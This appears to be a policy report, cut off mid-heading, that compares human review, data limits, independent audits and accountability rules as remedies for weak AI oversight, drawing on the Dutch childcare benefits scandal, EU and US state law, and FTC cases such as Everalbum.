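# Remedies for weak AI oversight: human review, data limits, independent audits and accountability rules compared

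## What weak oversight of AI means and where each remedy acts

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems score loan applications, rank job candidates, select benefit claims for inspection and suggest treatments to doctors. Some decide alone, but more often they give a score or recommendation to a person who makes the decision. The most capable systems also carry out long tasks for their users with little supervision. Oversight means the arrangements that let people notice when such a system has gone wrong and do something about it. Where those arrangements are weak, lawmakers and critics usually propose one of four remedies: having a person review the decisions, barring the system from certain data, having outsiders audit it, or holding somebody accountable for the harm it does.

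These remedies treat different weaknesses. An oversight gap is a point at which an AI system can cause harm and nobody is able, or obliged, to notice, stop or correct it. Ability and obligation can come apart: a caseworker may have a duty to check a file and no means of doing so, while a regulator may have the means and no duty. Gaps come in four kinds:

- Nobody checks the single decision. A refusal or a fraud flag takes effect before anyone with the knowledge and the power to change it has looked at it.
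- Nobody limits what the system takes in. Its designers use whatever data they hold, including data that have no bearing on the purpose.
- No outsider can verify what the organisation says about its system. Regulators, journalists and the public have to take its word.
- Nobody answers for the harm. The people who suffer it cannot get an explanation, a correction or compensation, and those who caused it lose nothing.

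In this report, the developer is the organisation that builds an AI system or model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it on or for other people. One organisation can be both, but an employer may well buy a screening tool from a vendor that built it on a third company's model. A consequential decision is one that substantially affects a person's access to work, credit, housing, health care, education, insurance or public benefits. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so models lose the label as more capable ones arrive.

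### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

All four gaps appeared in one Dutch welfare scheme. The Netherlands refunds part of what working and studying parents pay for childcare, up to 96% for low-income households. It pays in advance and settles up later, so an error on a form can leave parents owing money. The tax authorities run the scheme, and from 2011 the government pressed them to pursue fraud much harder. In 2013 the tax authorities adopted a "risk classification model" to pick out applications likely to be wrong, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

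The fullest account of how the model worked is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 investigation report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Staff trained the model on past applications that they had classed as correct or incorrect. Training produced a scorecard that gave points for each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. The points added up to a risk score between 0 and 1. The model scored a month's applications together, and caseworkers manually checked the hundred with the highest scores. Payment to a family could stop during this check.

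One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The director of the benefits office told investigators that a foreign nationality raised the score but could not produce a high one without other indicators. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, still found the indicator unlawful and discriminatory. Foreigners qualify for the benefit if they live in the country lawfully, and the model had no indicator for that. The regulator's later decision to fine the tax authorities, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), described a better indicator: Dutch nationality, or an EU nationality with registration in a Dutch municipality, or another nationality with a valid residence permit. The regulator also found that the office held records of a second nationality for 1.4 million people, which it did not need. Press accounts have confused these two findings. DutchNews.nl's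 *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) described dual nationality as the risk factor, but the model treated a Dutch citizen with two passports as Dutch. Officials also used nationality more crudely outside the model. According to Amnesty International, they investigated all 6,047 applicants of Ghanaian nationality after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians.

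The flagged families nominally had a human reviewer, but the caseworker who opened the file could not see which indicators had produced the score, and so knew that a family was under suspicion without being able to check the reasoning. Amnesty International reads the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, as giving people a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision only when it is fully automated. On that reading, human review left the flagged families without this right, while applicants with low scores had it because their applications went through automatically.

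For two years, outsiders got wrong answers about the office's use of nationality. The data protection authority received a tip in April 2017 that the office was recording second nationalities and might be using nationality to select people for checks. In July 2017 the tax administration replied in writing that it held no such records and did not select on nationality. The benefits director conceded in April 2019 that this was incorrect or incomplete. The National Ombudsman published a critical report in August 2017 on the treatment of several hundred families, but could not establish what part nationality played in the model. The government was free to ignore the Ombudsman's advice and did so. The official finding on nationality came in July 2020, seven years after the model went into use.

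Families had almost no recourse. Officials asked them for more evidence but would not say what was missing, and a single missing signature could cost a family everything it had received. If parents labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, the office automatically gave them a second label, for intent or gross negligence, which barred them from paying in instalments. The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), concluded that parents "never had a chance" and that administrative judges had helped to keep the harsh approach going until October 2019. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. By that June, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims and 19,000 of them had received compensation of at least €30,000. In November 2021 the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the use of nationality. In April 2022 it imposed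 a further fine of €3.7 million for a separate fraud blacklist of 270,000 people, many of them wrongly listed, as the Associated Press reported in *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

The algorithm was only one cause of this harm. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal, and at a hundred files a month, or 1,200 a year, it cannot account for most of the tens of thousands of people harmed. Rigid legislation, the rule that one error forfeited the whole benefit, and the pursuit of parents in groups caused much of the harm. The parliamentary inquiry did not examine risk profiling by nationality, because its terms of reference excluded it. The case is therefore good evidence of how the four gaps combine, but weaker evidence of how much harm better oversight of the model alone would have prevented.

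Agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia currently use systems that appear to flag some groups disproportionately in the search for benefit fraud, according to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*. The article relied on local campaign groups and a 2023 investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. In May 2026, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported.

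### When each remedy acts

Data limits act earliest. The usual form is data minimisation, the rule that an organisation may collect, use and keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Applied to the Dutch model, this rule would have removed the citizenship indicator in 2013, before the system scored any family. It can also act later, by requiring an organisation to delete data it already holds.

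Human review acts on individual decisions. A person who can change the result examines the system's output before or after it takes effect. Review before the output takes effect matters more, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions. An operator can still prevent harm at that stage, while later review can at most repair it. Reviewers need time, information and authority, and they also have to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

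A reviewer handling a single case cannot settle whether the agency should have adopted the system at all. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, proposes institutional oversight of that decision. The agency would have to justify the system in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and could not use it until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. The Dutch tax authorities carried out no human rights assessment of their model before they used it.

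An independent audit is an assessment of a system or a company against stated criteria by a body that neither built nor runs it. Audits have the most flexible timing of the four remedies. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) distinguishes audits before deployment, which test for expected risks, from audits after deployment, which examine what the system did and can be periodic, continuous or a response to a particular event. An auditor may look at the model, the product built on it, or how the organisation governs both. Where a deployer relies on another company's model, the auditor may need access to both firms. An audit only produces information, so someone else has to act on it to correct any problems.

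Accountability mechanisms are rules that make an identified party explain, report, repair or pay for harm done by an AI system. Examples include liability in court and a duty to file incident reports, which notify an authority or the public that a system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. Most of these rules apply only after something has gone wrong, but the prospect of them can change behaviour sooner. The timing of events in the Dutch case hints at this. Investigators visited the benefits office in April 2019. In June the office stopped running database searches by nationality, and that summer it began to delete second nationalities from its files. The fine came more than two years later. Press and parliamentary attention was also intense in 2019, so the changes cannot be attributed to the investigation alone.

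### Four yardsticks

Because these remedies act at such different moments, this report compares them on four common measures: what each can catch, what burden it imposes and on whom, what it makes designers change, and how enforceable it is.

The errors a remedy can catch depend on where it acts. A well-informed caseworker could have found that a particular family had done nothing wrong, but could not have learned from single files that the model sent foreign parents for checking more often than Dutch ones. An auditor with the whole set of scores can find that kind of pattern. A ban on using nationality would have removed that indicator but left any others that correlated with it. None of these three remedies would have changed the rule that a missing signature forfeited the whole benefit.

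Oversight takes up the regulator's budget and the developer's time, and it can also burden the people under review. Each manual check of a Dutch file could delay money that a household needed for childcare. The way an organisation funds its checks can also distort them. The Dutch tax authorities had to show that the money recovered through fraud detection covered its cost. Amnesty International points out that this rewarded them for taking back as much as possible, whether or not the accusation was right.

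Remedies also differ in whether they change how designers build the next system or leave the design alone and deal with its failures one at a time. The tax administration removed the citizenship indicator from the model in October 2018, before the investigators' visit and before any finding against it. It gave a technical reason, that retraining had shown the indicator no longer helped to predict errors. By that account, the indicator would have stayed if it had kept predicting well. A remedy does well on this measure if it gives designers a reason to leave such an indicator out from the start, or to build a screen that shows caseworkers why they have been given a file.

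Enforceability is how far someone with the power and the means can detect a breach, prove it and penalise it. The Dutch authority had trouble with each step. It learned of the problem from a tip, and then received a false denial. Its proof was incomplete because an official had deleted database searches and their results, and nobody had documented the model's training before March 2016. The tax administration said it had used the citizenship indicator since 2013, but the authority could confirm only the last two and a half years from records. It gained the power to fine such breaches only in January 2016, so earlier conduct did not count towards the amount of the fine. It also missed its autumn 2020 target for a sanction because it was short of staff, a spokesman told Computable, a Dutch technology magazine. The authority had these difficulties even though the law already prohibited the conduct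 and the public body it was investigating eventually admitted everything.

### Evidence about one kind of system may not fit another

Much of the evidence about these remedies comes from everyday decision systems like the Dutch one, or from tools that screen job applicants. Such a system repeats one task, and investigators can compare its results across groups of people. In the Dutch case, they could also find the offending indicator on a scorecard. A frontier model has no such scorecard and does thousands of different tasks. Some of the harms that worry its critics are also rare and severe, so a large sample of ordinary outputs may not include any of them.

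The access an auditor needs depends on what they are checking for. An auditor who suspects bias can often learn a lot by feeding inputs to a system and looking for patterns in the outputs. Diakopoulos notes that having a language model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, helps when testing whether someone could remove its safety training, because the test is to retrain the model and see whether its safeguards survive. A hiring-tool audit that succeeded with limited access therefore doesn't prove that the same access would be enough for a frontier model.

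Some findings may generalize better than others. If tired reviewers defer to a machine whose answers sound confident, the cause lies partly in the reviewers, so the problem would probably persist with a more capable machine. But someone still has to make and test that argument for each setting. Findings from frontier models need the same caution. A frontier model's refusal to help with a weapon in a test is no evidence that a lender using the same model treats two applicants with equal incomes alike.

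## The case for human review of AI decisions

Supporters of human review argue that a model scores only the facts its designers chose to give it, while a person's case may depend on some other fact. The Colorado Department of Law gives an example in *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, a draft that the state published in August 2026 to spell out a new right to human review. A property company uses a scoring system to decide which tenants may renew their leases. The system counts one tenant's recorded breaches of the rental agreement and predicts that she will stop paying, so the company declines to renew. Investigations had found her not at fault for some of those breaches, but the system's data did not include the findings. Running the system again would give the same answer, but a person who reads her evidence could reach a different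 one.

The rest of the argument is about how an institution should treat the tenant, whether or not its decision was accurate. A reviewer can listen to her and give reasons that answer what she said, and an identifiable person is then responsible for the result. The European Commission made these points as early as 1990, when it proposed the EU's first data protection law. It warned that people would lose their influence over powerful institutions that judged them only by their "data shadow". Its revised proposal of 1992 added that a computer's result looks so objective that an official may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. This tendency, now called automation bias, is a reason to keep people responsible for decisions, but also a reason to doubt that adding a human reviewer is enough. Researchers have since run experiments on reviewers to test whether it is.

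Some opponents think human judgment is part of the problem. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, warns that too much mandatory human involvement could bring back the inconsistency that well-designed automated tools reduce. Reviewers' discretion lets one accept the tenant's evidence and another ignore it. Supporters can reply that appeals reopen only contested decisions, but those who want a person to approve every case can't make that argument.

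### Before the decision, after it or by sample

Human review can take place at three points. A reviewer who must approve each output before it takes effect can prevent harm, but the work grows with every case, and most of the outputs will probably be right. An appeal comes afterwards, at the request of the person affected. It takes less labour and brings in facts the system never had, but it helps only people who know they can appeal and have the time to do it. In a sample check, the reviewer examines a selection of finished decisions. This can reveal a rising error rate, but it doesn't help people whose cases fall outside the sample.

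Utah is testing human review that decreases in stages. On October 5, 2026, it began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm a mistake can do and makes the light checks in the last stage easier to defend.

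If the physician found no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 prescriptions without an error, the upper limit would be about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physician notices every error and that later patients resemble the early ones. An error rate below 0.6% may be acceptable for a skin cream, but a drug that can kill would need far more than 500 reviewed cases.

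People who use frontier models as agents face a similar choice between requiring the agent to ask permission before each step and letting it finish the task and report back. The laws on human review described here mostly concern decisions about individuals and offer little guidance on that choice.

### What EU law counts as review

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A bank that relies on contract or consent must still let the customer obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, so in practice Article 22 often works as a right of appeal rather than a ban.

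Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In joint guidelines in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture to take a decision outside the article. They said the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Otherwise, any organisation could avoid the rule by employing a clerk to approve every score without reading it.

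The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated how likely the applicant was to repay, and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the agency would owe applicants no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the agency had arrived at the score.

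After SCHUFA, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 just by having a person at the end of the process, because the weight of the score in the decision also matters. It is unclear how far this extends, because the court ruled on scores that in effect settle a loan application, not on scores that send a file to a caseworker, as the Dutch benefits model did.

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many tools for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. The Act also requires deployers to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority.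 For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage against a database, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration and border work.

The Dutch caseworkers' screen gave no reasons for a score, which would be hard to reconcile with Article 14 of the AI Act. But Article 14 gives the family no right to demand a review, so they would have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR or on national law.

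### Whether a human in the process takes a system outside the rules

California and Colorado both have rules on automated decisions that start to apply on January 1, 2027, and they treat human involvement differently. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares the two. California's regulations cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer's involvement counts if it passes a three-part test:

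- The reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output.
- The reviewer analyses the output together with any other relevant information.
- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The regulations don't cover businesses that meet this test, or many small firms. Other businesses must tell people about the system before using it. They must also either let people opt out in favour of another process or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, and the business chooses which. They don't have to offer either for a hiring or admissions tool that only assesses applicants' ability to perform, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

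*Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which the governor signed on May 14, 2026, also covers tools that only assist. It applies to technology that helps to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual, but the output must "materially influence" a consequential decision. An output does so if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, complained that this threshold was much lower than California's.

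In an example from the August draft rules, an employer gives a job candidate's automated score the same weight as the scores from staff who interviewed the candidate. Colorado treats the system as covered, so a rejected candidate must receive an explanation of the system's role and can ask for a review. California's regulations, however, would not apply to the same employer if its staff understood the automated score, weighed it with everything else and were free to decide against it.

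California's approach rewards a company for putting a competent person in the process before the decision, when review is most useful. But the company first judges whether its own reviewers pass the test, and a candidate who has received no notice will find it hard to challenge that judgment. Colorado's approach leaves the candidate better informed but gives the employer less reason to improve the original decision, because the employer's duties may remain however good its staff are.

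Colorado's regulators have since moved closer to California. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two readings of "materially influence". Under Standard 1, an output would fall outside the term only if its effect was trivial, regardless of how much other factors counted. Under Standard 2, it would fall outside the term if it was not a substantial factor, for instance because other information played a significantly larger role. Under both standards, the output is presumed to have influenced the decision if it concerns the individual, the decision-maker saw it before or while deciding, and the decision agrees with it. The deployer can rebut this presumption with evidence.

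The department adopted Standard 2 in a revised draft of October 6, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby. An employer can now argue that the score fell below the threshold because its recruiters independently studied other substantial information. This resembles California's test, except that the employer has to overcome the presumption and the other information generally has to have counted for much more than the score.

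Standard 1 had one advantage over Standard 2: its list of evidence of independence included a judgment that the decision-maker recorded before seeing the system's output. Rewarding this practice directly counters automation bias, because people cannot be swayed by a score they have not seen. However, the October draft accepts "other contemporaneous evidence" of independence, which might include such a record.

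### Colorado's right to review

In Colorado, people who receive an adverse outcome, such as a refusal, a termination or materially worse terms, have a right to ask for "meaningful human review" and reconsideration, to the extent commercially reasonable. According to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, training for the review, and access to information about the system's inputs, limitations and principal factors. The reviewer must also consider primary evidence and not default to the system's output.

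The act's list of subjects includes health care and insurance, but the right is limited in both. The Senate's text of May 6 exempted most health-care providers, except when they act as employers, and treated insurers as compliant if they were subject to a separate Colorado law on insurance algorithms.

The August draft added detail to each part of the definition. Reviewers had to be trained in accuracy and objectivity, the information the system considers, and enough of the subject to recognise when more evidence would help. "Whenever feasible", the reviewer had to be someone other than the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. Senior managers could not steer the reviewer, and the company had to protect the reviewer from retaliation. The company could not use automated decision-making technology to assist in the review. It had 45 days to finish and had to give reasons specific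 to the evidence, not just explain the system's general logic.

Whether a deployer must provide human review depends largely on what "commercially reasonable" means. The August draft listed seven factors, including the size of the harm, whether it is reversible, the marginal cost of the review and the supply of qualified reviewers. The deployer would have to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable. If the harm was a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", the draft presumed that review was reasonable unless it was technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome.

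Examples in the draft show how the reviewer would choose what to examine. For the tenant whose record omitted the findings in her favour, checking the software would be pointless, so the reviewer considers her new evidence. In a variation, the tenant's data are correct, she has no violations and she has always paid on time, yet the system predicts that she won't pay. The reviewer then suspects a malfunction and examines the system. If the company cannot correct it, the reviewer has to decide the case afresh from the evidence.

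In another example, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card at the checkout. The reviewer confirms only that the system worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off, without substantively examining the underlying evidence. This is sensible for a low-stakes decision, but it gives up most of what supporters want from review. The reviewer doesn't ask whether the cut-off was a fair test of this customer, or whether the customer had a good explanation for the low score. Such a review is also hard to reconcile with the act's requirement that a reviewer consider relevant primary evidence.

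The August draft also said that a company should, where possible, suspend the adverse outcome until the review was finished. Someone losing a lease or a benefit would keep it during the review, so the appeal would work almost like approval in advance. Someone refused a new loan would gain much less, because suspending the refusal would not give them the money.

### What business groups and privacy advocates want changed

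The US Chamber of Commerce argues that the state's rules include requirements that the legislature did not enact. In *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the department in September to drop the independence requirement, which would be hard to meet for small businesses and in specialised fields with few qualified people. The words "whenever feasible" already partly address this difficulty, but they did not apply to the protections against steering and retaliation.

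The Chamber also wants to remove the ban on AI help, which it says would make reviews slow and costly in sectors such as insurance, where AI-assisted review is standard. The ban looks narrower than this complaint implies. The act does not count a tool as automated decision-making technology if a person uses it solely to summarise, organise or translate information for human review of administrative processing. A reviewer could therefore probably use software to condense a long file, but not to produce a second score, which would expose the reviewer to the same automation bias that the review is supposed to correct.

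The Chamber has a stronger case against a sentence in the August draft that treated a full reversal as a sign of meaningful review. In its July comments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) said that the question should be whether reviewers have the practical ability to override the system, not whether they routinely do so. It also asked the department to state that a reviewer who agrees with the system has not necessarily failed to review properly. This is right for any single case, since many automated refusals are correct. But it makes sham reviews harder to spot, because a reviewer who studies every file and one who opens none can both have the power to override the system and never use it. Records can help to tell the two apart, and the August draft required companies to keep review times, the evidence available and a written justification. The Chamber wants less documentation because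 detailed records could be used against companies in court.

In October, Crenshaw argued for the Chamber that the presumption of influence confuses correlation with causation, because it applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same answer as the system, and that it therefore removes the incentive to carry out human review. Agreement is indeed weak evidence of influence. But only the deployer has the records that could show what happened, and under Standard 2 it has a way to rebut the presumption if its staff have done an independent analysis. The objection is strongest where decisions are so numerous and small that assembling the evidence would cost more than the review.

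*Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026) sets out the position of SIFMA, the trade association for banks, brokers and asset managers. SIFMA wants reviewers to be judged on their competence and authority, without requiring a separate organisational structure. It also wants companies to be allowed to refuse review of high-volume decisions, such as credit card and job application denials, if they tell the applicant clearly which criteria led to the denial. It would limit "basic human need" to food, shelter, clothing and medical care, and it says the act gives the department no power to require companies to suspend a decision during review.

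The proposed exemption for high-volume decisions would remove much of the protection of human review, because these are the decisions in which a person is least likely to have looked at the file the first time. A clear statement of the criteria would help an applicant whose data were wrong, but not one whose circumstances the criteria didn't cover.

SIFMA also asks the state to declare that a system does not materially influence a decision when it only selects cases for human review. The Dutch benefits model did this, so a similar system would fall outside the act on SIFMA's reading, even though selection alone could put a family's payments at risk. The Senate's text also excluded technology used for fraud prevention, so such a system might be exempt even if the state rejected SIFMA's request.

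Privacy advocates want stricter rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, has worked on the issue with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. In July, EPIC (2026) asked the department to use its rules to close loopholes in the act itself. After the public hearing on October 26, EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step but said deployers could use some provisions to evade responsibility. Its counsel, Kara Williams, made the same complaint in testimony at the hearing.

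The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on human review by January 1, 2027, the day the right takes effect. The written comment period closed with the hearing, and the department does not appear to have issued final rules by early December. Companies therefore know whom the act accepts as a reviewer, but not yet how independent the reviewer must be or whether they must suspend a decision during the review.

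## The case for limiting the data AI systems may collect and use

The tenant in Colorado's example can win back her lease only if she learns of the error, knows that she can ask for a review and has time to ask for one. Supporters of data limits want protection that doesn't depend on these steps. If the law stops landlords from collecting a piece of information, every tenant benefits, including those who would never have asked for a review.

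Supporters of data limits mainly argue that nobody can leak, steal or misuse a record that does not exist. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West run the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation that studies the social and economic effects of AI. Their 2023 testimony to a House subcommittee, *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, gives the example of Afghanistan, where the Taliban obtained biometric records from American-managed databases. People cannot change their fingerprints the way they can change a stolen password.

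Data limits also prevent companies from reusing data. A company that holds data for one purpose will be tempted to use it for others, and AI training has become a common one. In Senate testimony the following year, Kak and Myers West pointed out that Meta and Google had changed their terms to allow AI training on user data. Models can also reveal personal information from their training data. In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to do this by telling it to repeat the word "poem" forever.

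Profiling is the third concern. Data brokers buy and sell personal details that other companies can use to deny people credit, housing or education. Brokers can't sell details that nobody has collected, although an AI system may still infer some of them from other facts.

These examples show that the harms are real, but not how often a legal limit prevents them. The Dutch tax authorities kept records of second nationality that they did not need, even though the law already forbade it.

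### How the GDPR limits data

Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use the data in a way that conflicts with those purposes. Data minimisation restricts the data to what those purposes require, and storage limitation restricts how long the organisation may keep the data in a form that identifies people.

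Suppose a bank is deciding whether to lend someone money. It has to state that purpose. It can then ask about the applicant's income and debts, but not about hobbies, which the decision does not require. If the bank later wants to train a marketing model on old applications, it has to show that the new use is compatible with the original one or find another legal ground, such as the applicants' consent. Once it no longer needs a file for the loan or for its legal duties, it has to delete or anonymize the file.

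The United States has no general federal law of this kind, but its consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has enforced similar limits in particular cases. Kak and Myers West cite the FTC's case against Amazon, which had to pay a fine for keeping children's data indefinitely and using them to improve its voice assistant, Alexa.

All three GDPR limits depend on the purpose for which data is used, so they restrict some systems much more than others. They rule out most of what a bank could find out about a person when the purpose is to decide a loan application, but very little when the purpose is to develop a general-purpose AI model, because almost any text might be useful for that. The limits are therefore easier to apply to everyday decision systems than to frontier models.

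Regulators can still use privacy law against a frontier developer. In 2023 Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT over concerns that OpenAI had broken the law by collecting personal data on a mass scale. It lifted the ban after OpenAI disclosed more about its practices and let users keep their conversations out of training. Kak and Myers West see this as proof that countries with privacy laws can respond quickly to new technology. But an opt-out protects only the people who use it, a weakness that data limits are meant to avoid.

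### Stricter tests and outright bans

Some lawmakers have tried to give companies less room to define their own data needs. A survey by the industry-funded Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2025) lists 16 US states that let a business collect data reasonably necessary for the purposes it has disclosed to the consumer. Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, a 2024 law that took effect in 2025, is stricter. It lets a business collect only data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate for supplying the specific product or service the consumer asked for.

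The difference matters for AI training. In most of the 16 states, an online shoe shop could name "developing AI models" as a purpose in its privacy notice and then argue that it needs its customers' browsing histories to do so. In Maryland, it would have to connect its need for the histories to providing the shoes. Other states and Congress have considered Maryland's standard, but none had adopted it by December 2025.

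Maryland's test still requires somebody to judge what is necessary. A bright-line rule avoids that judgment by naming the data or use it forbids. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans using AI to build or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV footage, no matter how useful the database would be.

Illinois reaches a similar result by requiring consent. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act bars companies from collecting face data and other biometrics without permission. The American Civil Liberties Union used the act to sue Clearview AI, which claimed to have taken more than 10 billion faceprints from photos online. A company that scrapes billions of photos has no practical way to ask everyone in them, so the consent requirement worked much like a ban. The settlement permanently bars Clearview from offering its face database to most businesses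 and other private parties. But it does not restrict police outside Illinois, and police within the state can use the database after five years.

AI Now wants Congress to enact a binding data minimisation rule and ban specific practices. Kak and Myers West suggest banning targeted advertising to children and "emotion recognition", which is supposed to detect a person's feelings from data such as a face or voice. They stress that such rules apply whether or not people have consented. This is especially important at work, where an employee can hardly refuse monitoring software the employer has installed.

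One argument for bans is that they are easier to enforce than a general principle. A regulator enforcing a ban only has to prove that the company did the forbidden thing, rather than win a dispute about what a system needs against the company that knows the system best. But bans would not give regulators more staff or raise the fines, and the law professor Daniel Solove argues in *Enforcing Privacy Law* (2026) that governments rarely penalise companies severely or often enough to outweigh what they gain by breaking the rules. Bans can also miss practices that nobody foresaw when the law was written, which is a good reason to keep the general principle as well.

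### Everalbum and the deletion of models

A company that trains a model on data it should not have used keeps most of the benefit even if it later deletes the data. The FTC addressed this problem in its case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever.

Everalbum used its customers' photos to develop face recognition technology that it marketed to businesses. According to the FTC's complaint, the app turned on face recognition automatically and did not let users turn it off, except in three US states and the EU. The exceptions suggest that strict privacy laws had already influenced the design. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum promised to delete the photos and videos of people who deactivated their accounts but kept the files indefinitely.

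The FTC proposed a settlement in January 2021 and made it final that May. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but had to delete three things:

- the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts
- the "face embeddings", or numerical descriptions of faces, that it had made from the photos of users who had not expressly agreed to this
- every model or algorithm that it had developed with biometric information from Ever's users.

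Everalbum also had to get express consent before using people's biometric data in this way again, and it had reporting and compliance duties for twenty years, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data*. The World Privacy Forum, a research and advocacy group, asked for fines and public compliance reports. The FTC agreed to publish the report due after one year, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*.

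FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that the order made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception", in a statement quoted in the World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*. He called this a course correction, because the commission had previously let companies that broke data protection law keep algorithms that got much of their value from the data. An earlier FTC order, issued in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, also covered algorithms, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*.

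The FTC's order was powerful because it covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the users' biometric information. Everalbum could not keep a model by showing that most of its training data came from elsewhere. A company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but if it may lose its product, it has a reason to check where its data came from before training.

The FTC accused Everalbum of deceiving its users, not of collecting more data than it needed. A company that had openly described the same practices might have escaped this charge. A regulator also seems unlikely to use the same wording against a frontier developer. A model trained on much of the public internet almost certainly contains some data that the developer had no right to use, and the order would require the developer to destroy the entire model because of that data. Large developers may find such a drastic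 threat hard to believe, so it may deter them less than it deters the developer of a photo app.

### Solove's case for company responsibility

Many privacy laws rely on people to exercise their own rights, such as the right to see, correct or delete their data or to refuse certain uses. Solove and Hartzog (2024) call this the "Individual Control Model" and argue that it has failed to give people power over their data. Exercising a privacy right usually leads one company to change one record once, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Doomed Quest for Individual Privacy* (2023), which summarizes Solove's earlier work. Even people who delete all their data remain exposed, because companies can infer things about them from other people's data. Solove accepts that individual rights sometimes push companies into better practices, but thinks they leave mass data collection largely intact.

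Solove took the argument further in the summer of 2026, in an essay for *The Wall Street Journal* and a paper, *How to Maintain Our Privacy in the AI Age*. The security expert Bruce Schneier summarised the position in *Protecting Privacy in an AI Era* (2026). Solove wants the law to hold companies responsible for what they do with data, much as it does with makers of food and drugs. The proposed measures are:

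- rigorous data minimisation
- fiduciary duties, which would oblige companies to act in the interests of the people whose data they hold
- liability for negligent or reckless design
- liability for algorithms that cause harm
- review of new technologies by several groups with a stake in them.

The comparison with food is persuasive on individual control. Nobody expects shoppers to test their groceries for bacteria, and it's no more realistic to expect them to investigate every company that holds their data. But food inspectors can measure contamination against a fixed limit, while the amount of data a company needs is harder to measure and depends on what the company is trying to do.

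Solove only partly supports putting data limits first. Data minimisation is one measure on Solove's list, and two of the others are forms of liability. On this view, limiting data reduces the number of things that can go wrong, and companies remain liable for those that still do.

### The case for a flexible reading

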